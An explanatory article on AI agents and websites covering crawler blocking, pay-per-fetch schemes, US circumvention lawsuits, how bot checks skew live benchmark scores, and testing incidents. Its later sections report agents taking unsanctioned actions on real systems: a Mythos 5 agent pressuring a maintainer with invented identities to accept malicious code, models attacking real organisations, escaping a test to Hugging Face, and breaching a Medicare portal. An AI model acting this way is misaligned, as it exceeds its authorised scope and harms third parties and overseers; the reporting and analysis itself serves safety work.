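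The proxy identifies the crawlers of archives and researchers correctly, but they lose access because the category it puts them in is too broad. Liu and colleagues classify CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, as a collector of AI training data, but they also used Common Crawl's archive to study how robots.txt files had changed since 2022. A site that blocks CCBot to avoid AI training also disappears from the record that such studies depend on. Some site owners block archives deliberately. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive's copies.

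A screen reader runs inside an ordinary browser, so a network block rarely affects it. But a blind reader may prefer to have the news read to her by an agent that runs on its developer's servers. If the newspaper follows Cloudflare's recommendation, the proxy will block that agent from every page with an advertisement.

Galilee and colleagues warn site owners about agents: "Block it and you block your customer." Cloudflare's recommendation is consistent with this warning for a page that earns money only from advertising, since an agent's user pays that site nothing. It is a poor fit for a newspaper that also sells subscriptions, because the proxy would refuse a subscriber's agent on pages she has already paid for.

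Shops have more to lose from blocking. Akamai reports that online retailers first blocked AI agents but quickly changed course, and that travel companies have welcomed them. Akamai makes an exception for concert tickets and limited-edition trainers, where agents can now do what resellers' custom bots did. A shop might therefore admit agents in general but refuse them on the day of a popular release.

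Blocking also has the most effect on agents that identify themselves. The proxy can easily refuse an agent that signs its requests, but one that runs in its user's browser and appears as Chrome will probably get in. Developers whose identified agents are refused have a reason to stop identifying them. Charging those agents instead would leave developers some reason to keep identifying them.

### Paying for one page

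HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, has reserved the status code 402, "Payment Required", since the 1990s, but no standard way of using it caught on. Cloudflare revived it in July 2025 for a scheme called Pay Per Crawl, in which a site owner can admit, refuse or charge each crawler. Suppose a crawler asks for a recipe without offering to pay. Shortened, the exchange looks like this:

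```
GET /leek-tart HTTP/1.1
Host: recipes.example

HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.005

GET /leek-tart HTTP/1.1
Host: recipes.example
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.005

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.005
```

Cloudflare first replies with a price instead of the requested page. If the price is acceptable, the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay. Cloudflare then sends the page with a note of the charge, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. A crawler can skip the first round by stating the most it will pay. It must sign its requests so that no one else can use its name and run up its operator's bill.

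x402, an open standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, needs no account with a middleman. Its 402 reply gives the price and an address to pay. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and attaches it to the second request as proof of payment. The site, or a service it uses, checks the transfer and sends the page.

TollBit, a start-up, runs a marketplace where publishers charge AI companies for access. Publishers can also state their terms in a format called Really Simple Licensing (RSL), in which a line in robots.txt points to a file that lists permitted uses and the price of each.

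| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who collects | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | The site owner | Cloudflare | One fetch of a page |
| TollBit | The site owner, who can vary it by page and bot | TollBit | A page for a stated use, such as a summary |
| RSL | The site owner, or a collective that negotiates for its members | The site owner or the collective | A licence for listed uses, such as search or training |
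| x402 | The site owner | The site owner, sometimes through a payment service | One page or one API call |

Paying to fetch a page is separate from licensing its content. Someone who pays half a cent through x402 receives the recipe, but the payment does not determine whether she may train a model on it. A site can set those terms in an RSL file, but the file does not block crawlers, so the site still needs a proxy to refuse those that have no licence.

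Charging per page also exposes agents to a new kind of fraud, because an agent pays before it sees the page. A dishonest site could generate thousands of worthless pages and charge for each. Galilee and colleagues expect users to set a budget for their agent once. A budget would limit the loss, but the agent's software would also need to avoid sites that had sold it worthless pages before.

Little public information exists about how much charging crawlers earns. Galilee and colleagues write that a recipe site that never made a profit from advertising could make one by charging "a fraction of a cent per fetch". They sell the payment tools, and they give no prices, volumes or publisher income to support the claim. The large sums that have become public come from private licences. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google's licence with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year.

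### A break-even price

Suppose a recipe page earns $5 per thousand human visits, or half a cent per visit, and used to get 100,000 visits a month. Its income was $500. If AI answers replace a share s of those visits, the page loses 500s dollars. If AI companies pay for F fetches a month, the price that makes up the loss is

p = 500s / F dollars.

| Share of visits lost | Income lost | Price with 30,000 paid fetches | With 3,000 | With 300 |
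|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | 0.17 cents | 1.7 cents | 17 cents |
| 30% | $150 | 0.5 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| 47% | $235 | 0.78 cents | 7.8 cents | 78 cents |

The last row uses the drop in clicks from 15% to 8% in the Pew figures that Srinivasan cites. It treats the summaries as the cause of the whole difference, which probably overstates their effect, since Google may show summaries mostly for questions that lead to few clicks anyway.

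A fraction of a cent per fetch would replace the lost revenue only if AI companies paid for about one fetch for every visit the page loses. They can pay for fewer by reusing a stored copy, as OpenAI's system did for about 30 minutes in Chen and colleagues' tests. A 30-day month has 1,440 half-hours, so OpenAI would need to buy the page at most about 1,440 times a month if one copy served all its customers. If OpenAI were the only buyer, it would have to pay over 10 cents per fetch to replace the $150.

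At that price the buyer may go elsewhere, because the web has many free recipes for leek tart. Reddit could negotiate a large licence partly because no other site has the same posts.

A price per fetch suits training even less. Copying a site's thousand recipes once, at half a cent each, costs $5, and a model trained on them may use them to answer questions for years. Payment for each use would fit better. RSL lets publishers ask for this, and Constantin reports that Cloudflare plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. But publishers would have to rely on someone else to count those answers.

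Google, whose summaries probably account for many of the lost visits, pays nothing under these schemes as long as the site admits Googlebot. Site owners can now opt out of Google's AI summaries, but that brings in no money. Publishers have also failed to get compensation in court. Penske Media and the education company Chegg argued that Google had broken a bargain in which they supplied pages and it sent readers. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports that Judge Amit Mehta accepted that publishers were suffering but found that their expectation of getting readers in return was "not an agreement."

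Site owners who only want to cover their costs have an easier task. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a non-profit data provider could let visitors who exceed its rate limit pay to continue. The charge only has to cover the cost of the extra requests, regardless of any change in human visits.

### Keeping out visitors who don't pay

These schemes work only if the site can block visitors who don't pay. If a crawler can get past the block for less than the price of the page, its operator has no commercial reason to pay. Even the most expensive solving service that Ousat and colleagues tested charged half a cent per CAPTCHA, the same as the price of the recipe in the example. A scraper also needs to rent IP addresses, but solving one CAPTCHA may give it access to many pages.

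Even if a site blocks every crawler, companies may still be able to get its content elsewhere. Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtained Reddit posts from Google's results pages, using a tool from SerpApi, a company that sells search results to other businesses.

Legal damages can make evasion more expensive than technical barriers do. Google sued SerpApi under a statute that provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). At half a cent a page, $200 would buy 40,000 pages. The damages would apply only if courts agree that getting past a bot check is circumvention.

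### Circumvention in the US courts

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if it normally requires a visitor to supply information or go through a process, authorised by the copyright owner, to reach the work. DVD encryption is the standard example. The section also forbids supplying tools for circumvention.

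| Case | What the defendant allegedly ignored or got past | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | robots.txt | December 2025: claim dismissed and a revised version refused |
| Google v. SerpApi | SearchGuard, Google's bot check | November 2026: dismissed a second time, with leave to amend |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others | SearchGuard | July 2026: main circumvention claims proceed. December 2026: most claims against another scraper, Oxylabs, proceed too |
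| YouTube creators v. ByteDance | YouTube's technical protections | October 2026: claims proceed |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Reddit's user agreement | September 2026: contract claim proceeds |

All of these rulings came before trial, when judges take the plaintiff's factual claims as true and ask whether they would amount to a violation.

On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein rejected the argument by Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other media sites, that ignoring robots.txt counts as circumvention, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes him as writing that a crawler can reach the page without any step except "impertinently disregarding" the request.

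Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and about changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot. Stein (2025) refused to allow them in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis motion to amend* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that his reason was again that robots.txt does not effectively control access.

A bot check stops visitors, so the SearchGuard cases are harder. SearchGuard, Google's system, sends unfamiliar visitors a challenge, a small program that a normal browser runs without its user noticing. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones and shares the solution to a challenge with browsers that never solved it. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California accepted that this could be circumvention, but she dismissed the case because many results pages contain nothing copyrighted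 and Google had not shown that the owners of copyrighted material on the other pages had authorised SearchGuard to protect it.

Google amended its complaint in August, adding the argument that Reddit had "specifically asked Google to employ technical measures" against scrapers, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. The judge dismissed the case again in November because Google had not alleged enough to show the content was creative enough for copyright, Weld (2026) reports in *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*. The judge gave Google until 30 November to try again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) stresses that the judge did not rule that scraping was lawful.

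Reddit did better in New York with the same bot check, SearchGuard. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported the ruling on 31 July. SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that anyone may read. The judge disagreed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) recounts that he compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found that Reddit's several-sentence excerpts could be creative enough for copyright.

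Although the two courts reached different results, both held that a company can sue without owning the copyright, and both accepted that disguising a program as a person can be circumvention. Loeb & Loeb explain that the New York judge distinguished Reddit's complaint from Google's first one because Reddit had described the restrictions in its licence in detail. Google's second complaint borrowed those details and still failed, so the remaining disagreement may be about how much a plaintiff must say about the content itself.

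Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts. He also warns that toll booths aimed at AI companies block everyone else too. The New York court answered the ownership objection four days later. Reddit has written tens of thousands of posts itself, and its user agreement lets it authorise protection for the rest. Masnick's warning about toll booths still applies, because SearchGuard stops a researcher's program just as it stops SerpApi's.

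Later rulings have mostly favoured the plaintiffs. The scraping company Oxylabs could not stop Reddit's suit by pointing to its legitimate customers or its base in Lithuania (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). In the ByteDance case, the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*).

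Reddit's suit against Anthropic avoids the circumvention question by relying mainly on the user agreement. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) describes a federal ruling in March that sent the case to state court because copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports that the contract, interference and unfair competition claims survived again in September. It attributes that ruling to a federal judge, but the judge was probably a state one, because Anthropic had filed a demurrer, a state-court motion.

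The New York ruling could also affect user-directed agents. Perplexity argued that any circumvention was by SerpApi, but the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented directly, because it set the parameters and ran the queries. A developer whose agent solves a CAPTCHA to fetch an article is in a similar position, even if the user could have opened the article herself. The developer could answer that the site had already let that user in, whereas Perplexity was allegedly filling a database. No court in these cases has decided whether a person's permission to read a page extends to her agent.

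## Testing agents on websites that block them

The blocks that keep out scrapers also hinder researchers measuring how well agents use the web. In a benchmark, each agent gets the same tasks and is scored on how many it completes. On live websites, that score depends partly on whether a bot check let the agent in.

### Copied sites and live sites

Researchers can avoid blocks by testing agents on copies of websites. WebArena's copies run on the researchers' own machines, so they can restore each site after a task and keep the correct answer the same. An agent can also place an order or delete an account without affecting anyone. In *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues agree that copies make tests easier to repeat, but object that mock sites offer few designs and kinds of interaction, and that saved copies of real pages leave an agent little room to explore. A copy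 also has no bot check or rate limit unless the researchers add one.

Live sites have real pop-ups, date pickers and bot checks, but they change. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, and many of these have passed, so researchers have to choose new ones. A date further ahead makes the task harder because the agent must click through more calendar months. Results also depend on where the agent connects from, since a site may show a cookie banner in the EU but not in the United States. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changes to websites, avoids live sites partly because CAPTCHAs interfere with automated tests and will probably become more restrictive.

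A live test may also break a site's rules. Amazon's terms restrict automated access, so a researcher who runs WebVoyager may breach them even if the agent only reads product pages.

Live benchmarks tend to avoid the actions that matter most to shops and their customers. *CAP* (2026) has 420 tasks on 108 live sites, but leaves out real purchases, private accounts and sending emails to keep the tests safe and repeatable. Researchers usually need a copy of a shop's website to test whether an agent pays the right amount.

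### What a block does to a score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks on live sites. Sites block it on 30, and it completes 49 of the other 70. Researchers want to know how many of the 100 it would have completed if every site had let it in.

| Calculation | Result | Assumption about the 30 blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 49 / 100 | 49% | The agent would have failed them all |
| 49 / 70 | 70% | It would have completed them at the same rate as the others |
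| (49 + 30) / 100 | 79% | It would have completed them all |

Without blocking, the agent would complete between 49% and 79% of these tasks. If it succeeds on S of N tasks and is blocked on B, the range runs from S/N to (S + B)/N, so its width is the share of tasks blocked.

The middle figure is not a reliable estimate, because sites don't block tasks at random. A site that blocks an agent usually blocks it on every task there, and some sites are much harder to use than others. When Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, it completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. If the 30 blocked tasks were as hard as those on Booking.com, an agent like Operator would complete about a third of them, and its success rate without blocking would be about 60%.

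Blocks can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent runs in an ordinary copy of Chrome, and sites block it on only five tasks. It completes 60 of the other 95. It scores higher than the first agent on all tasks, 60% to 49%, but lower on the tasks each one reached, 63% to 70%. Without blocks, it would complete between 60% and 65% of all tasks. That falls inside the first agent's range, so the results do not show which is better. Sites may also have blocked the second agent less often for reasons unrelated to its model. Ousat and colleagues found that the same agents could fail or pass a bot check depending on the browser and account they used.

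A user deciding whether to rely on an agent may care most about its raw success rate across all tasks, because she needs the task done whether or not a site blocks the agent. But that rate applies to her only if her browser and connection resemble those in the test. A developer comparing two models needs to separate blocked tasks from failed ones. Publishing the number of successes, failures and blocks for each site would serve both.

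### How live benchmarks count blocked tasks

Few developers have published such counts. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 sets of published WebVoyager results. In three, a CAPTCHA counted as a failure, and the other eight were published without saying how CAPTCHAs were treated. Tasks had also been removed in six of the 11, and three of those six were published without saying how many.

Removing tasks can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Browser Use's developers removed 55 of 643 tasks as impossible and reported that the open-source agent succeeded on 89% of the rest, or about 523 of 588. But Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 were difficult rather than impossible. If Browser Use had failed all 55, its rate on the full set would have been 81%, about the same as the 81.2% that another agent, Agent-E, achieved on that set. The two evaluations judged success differently,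 so the similar rates do not show that the agents were equally good.

A revised version of the WebVoyager benchmark has 535 tasks and stricter rules. A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. Researchers may repeat a run if a block or an outage stopped it, but not if the agent made a mistake. OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks under these rules, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original WebVoyager. The stricter rules explain at most part of the difference, because the new version also replaces easy tasks with harder ones and fails an agent that finds the answer on a site other than the required one.

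*Back to Basics*, an evaluation from the second half of 2026, tested agents on reduced versions of WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. It cut WebVoyager to 536 tasks by removing those that were out of date and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and removing nine sites that blocked the network left 280 tasks. A CAPTCHA on a login or sign-up page did not count as a block, since a task might not need an account. Removing only whole sites kept the researchers from discarding individual failures. They warn that their scores are not comparable with scores on the full sets.

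A researcher on another network could not simply reuse the list of nine sites, because different sites may block that network. The list also depends on how the agent presented itself. The software in *Back to Basics* never solved a CAPTCHA, but it identified itself as desktop Chrome and did not expose the flag that marks a browser as controlled by a program. An agent that identified itself as automated might have lost more than 20 tasks.

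The agents in *RMSWeb* (2026) normally sent a custom user-agent header for desktop Chrome, but it triggered the bot defences of the Cambridge Dictionary site. The researchers ran that site's 43 tasks separately without the custom header and added the results to the total. Those tasks made up 7% of the 588 in the evaluation, so keeping the header could have lowered a good agent's score by up to seven percentage points.

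The leading scores on a live benchmark can be only a few percentage points apart. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested combinations of models and agent software on Online-Mind2Web. The best combination, which used GPT-5, completed 42.3% of tasks at a cost of $171, and the next best, which used Claude Sonnet 4, completed 40.0% at a cost of $1,577. The top nine were within six points of each other. A year later, *Back to Basics* removed 20 tasks, or 6.7% of the benchmark. Blocks on that scale could change the order if they affected some combinations and not others.

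Researchers can reduce this problem by testing all agents from the same network, in the same browser and during the same period. *RMSWeb* ran all its models within the same time window and attempted every task three times. Such a test compares models fairly, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do in a customer's own browser.

### Scoring an agent that takes no for an answer

These benchmarks give no credit to an agent that respects a site's ban on automated visitors. In *RMSWeb*, a run succeeds only if the agent declares the task complete and passes a check, so an agent that stops and explains the ban to the user fails, while one that gets past the block and finds the answer succeeds. The agent that declined every CAPTCHA trial in the study by Ousat and colleagues would score zero on such a test, the same as an agent that tried every time and failed.

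This scoring rule can affect how agents behave, because developers also use benchmark judges in training. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, suggests using its automatic judge as a reward model, a program that scores an agent's work during training. If the judge checks only whether the agent finished the task, training will reward getting past websites' refusals, even if the developer never intended this.

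Akkil and colleagues write that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own is "both unrealistic and ethically problematic". Tests by Ousat and colleagues undermine the claim that it is unrealistic, since some agents repeatedly passed widely used bot checks. If a person solves the CAPTCHA, the agent has no reason to. But if the site bans agents altogether, the ban still applies after a person solves the CAPTCHA.

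Some tests measure whether agents follow rules. ScrapeBench, for example, tested whether they obeyed bans on scraping. Another benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench (2024), uses mock sites to assess agents' safety and trustworthiness.

A broader benchmark could combine tasks a site permits with tasks it refuses, and record each outcome separately. The table gives invented results for two agents on 80 permitted tasks and 20 refused ones.

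| What the agent did | Permitted: agent A | Permitted: agent B | Refused: agent A | Refused: agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within the site's rules | 64 | 68 | – | – |
| Declined and explained why | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Asked the user what to do | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Overrode the refusal | – | – | 18 | 2 |
| Tried and failed | 16 | 8 | – | – |

If every override led to a finished task, agent A would score 82% on an ordinary benchmark and agent B would score 70%. A would score higher only because it ignored refusals, since B completed more of the permitted tasks (85% compared with A's 80%).

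The test needs permitted tasks because an agent that declined everything would otherwise look perfect. Asking the user needs its own row because it is only sometimes the right response. If a site requires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the agent should ask the user to do it. If the site bans agents, she might choose another shop or do the task herself. But if the agent asks her and then continues on that site, researchers should count an override, since her permission does not change the site's rules. They should count it even if the agent fails to finish the task, because the site still has to handle the attempt.

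Combining the rows into a single score would require a penalty for each override. If each override subtracted one point and each completed task added one, a developer could offset every extra override with one extra completed task. Reporting the rows separately avoids this and lets site owners and users each look at the row that concerns them.

The hardest part of designing these tests is deciding what counts as a refusal. Site owners and developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent acting for one person, so researchers who treat every such file as a ban are taking a side. On a copied site, they can write an unambiguous rule and choose how strictly to enforce it, without burdening a real site. Copies therefore suit this kind of test better than live sites, as long as agents do not behave differently when they suspect a site is fake.

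### Tests that reached real people

Agents that wrongly believe they are in a simulation can also do harm. The clearest cases come from cybersecurity tests where researchers ask an agent to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed one such case in August 2026. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs of a test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

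| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code. The agents also broke the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

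AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off filters that normally block harmful requests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. The agents had no instruction not to target real people, because AISI had not thought one necessary. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would behave this way for an ordinary user.

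A clearer instruction might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when it was told explicitly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

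Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a simulation. The same principle would apply to a mock shop that refuses agents. If an agent overrides the refusal because it thinks the shop is fake, evaluators should still count this as bad behaviour, since the agent may think the same of a real shop.

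### Misconfigured tests

In other cases, the testers wrongly believed an agent was cut off from the internet. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

*AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped, but Anthropic thought even it had gone too far.

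Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the activity until Anthropic told them.

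OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which a target's invented name happened to match a real web address and the model attacked the real site. The two companies' disclosures are not fully independent, because both had used tests run by the same firm, Irregular, which traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario. SC Media distinguishes these cases from another OpenAI incident, which correcting a configuration would not have prevented. In that incident, models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test and reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

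### New rules for testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how staff design tests. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in these tests. They also check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, so that it doesn't resort to a forbidden route because the task is impossible.

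Companies also changed their procedures. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and introduced a classifier that monitors for aggressive behaviour in real time, according to the news outlet WDEZ. OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and when a test should stop, according to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. Irregular fixed the fault and began rechecking its test environments.

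SC Media proposes that every test leave a record of the exact configuration it used. If a tester later found a fault, its customers could tell which runs were affected without searching millions of records. If live benchmarks also recorded the network, browser and date of each run, other researchers could more easily work out whether a low score came from the agent or from a block.

Several of the new rules are based on a principle AISI (2026) stated in October, that a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, give it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

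The Australian guidance covers high-risk cybersecurity tests, but some of it would also suit a benchmark that sends agents to live shopping sites. Researchers cannot cut such an agent off from the internet, but they can restrict its browser to the sites on the task list, give it no working payment card, and block any form that would send a message or place an order.

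## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible party

When an agent places an order that nobody wanted, the site owner's first evidence is usually the server log. Suppose a customer complains that she asked her agent for one bag of dog food and received ten. The shop finds this entry, which is a single line in the log:

```
203.0.113.24 - customer4182 [13/Nov/2026:19:02:41 +0000]
"POST /orders HTTP/1.1" 200 512 "-"
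"Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36
(KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
```

The shop's log entry for an order of ten bags gives the visitor's IP address, the account, the time, the request, the server's status code (200 means success) and the user-agent string. From this the shop can tell that the order came through the customer's account, from software that identified itself as Chrome, but not whether an agent placed it, which agent it was, who gave the instruction, or whether ten bags were within the customer's limits. A signed request would show which organisation's software sent the order, but not what the customer had asked for.

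### Four parties with partial records

| Party | What it can know alone | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| User | What she asked for and allowed | What the agent did on each page |
| Agent developer | Her instructions and the agent's steps, if it keeps a record | What the site did with the request |
| Model provider | The text and pictures sent to the model, and its replies | Whether the agent's software carried out the replies correctly |
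| Site owner | The requests it received and what it sent back | Whether software made them, and on whose instruction |

Suppose a user asks an agent to order one bag. The model gives the quantity as 1, but the agent's software types the 1 in front of a 0 already in the box. The user remembers asking for one bag, the model provider's records show the right number, and the shop received a valid order for ten. Only the developer's keystroke log would reveal the mistake. Without it, the user, the model provider, and the shop could each honestly blame someone else.

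One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT agent. Other products split the roles among more parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, where HubSpot supplies the tools, OpenAI supplies the model, and a business sets up the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, which runs on a model the business cannot inspect. The index warns that such arrangements may leave nobody clearly responsible.

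Knowing what an agent did does not settle who is responsible for it. An appeals court treated Perplexity's Comet as a tool and found that the user had accessed Amazon's servers, but a user may know little about what her agent did there.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, with no customer involved. The break-in should have been easy to trace to a responsible party, because one company was the developer, the model provider and the source of the instruction.

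Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the early events from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The table adds the later public events.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
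| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
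| 24 September | The government announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident |

Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI's email said the agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It did this without an account or password, so the portal's log could not have tied the requests to a named person.

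For the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI had not documented the incident either. It found the breach only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search billions of past test and training runs. Services Australia remained unaware for another 29 days, a delay OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

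Services Australia did not notice the breach during that time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He also recommended that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The portal was outdated, and any intruder could have exploited the same flaw, so better security monitoring might have caught the agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had not detected the breach.

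A site owner can detect an intruder without learning which company is behind it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which suggests how much site owners depend on developers to come forward.

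The two sides also had trouble finding the right people to talk to. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that staff saw a technical problem and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties". The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, then helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security staff in San Francisco for the 22nd. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays a report that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd, but the released documents record several discussions between them on the 19th.

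After receiving the email, Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This check matters because a developer's first account may be incomplete. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* has since reported that it did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September the deputy prime minister described the agent's visits to three other government sites as normal, but by the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it non-public.

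### What developers disclose about their agents

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents for their Index. Unlike the Medicare agent, these were public products, and they included chat assistants, browser agents and tools for building business agents. The researchers relied on public documents and developers' corrections, as of 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
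| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes a stable user-agent string and IP ranges | 7 |
| Agent uses a Chrome-like user-agent string and a home or local address | 6 |
| Agent signs its requests | 1 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| User can see a detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

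A site owner could check only seven agents' identities against published details, and six looked much like ordinary customers. At least 17 fit neither description. Platforms for building business agents generally leave it to the businesses to tell people they are dealing with AI.

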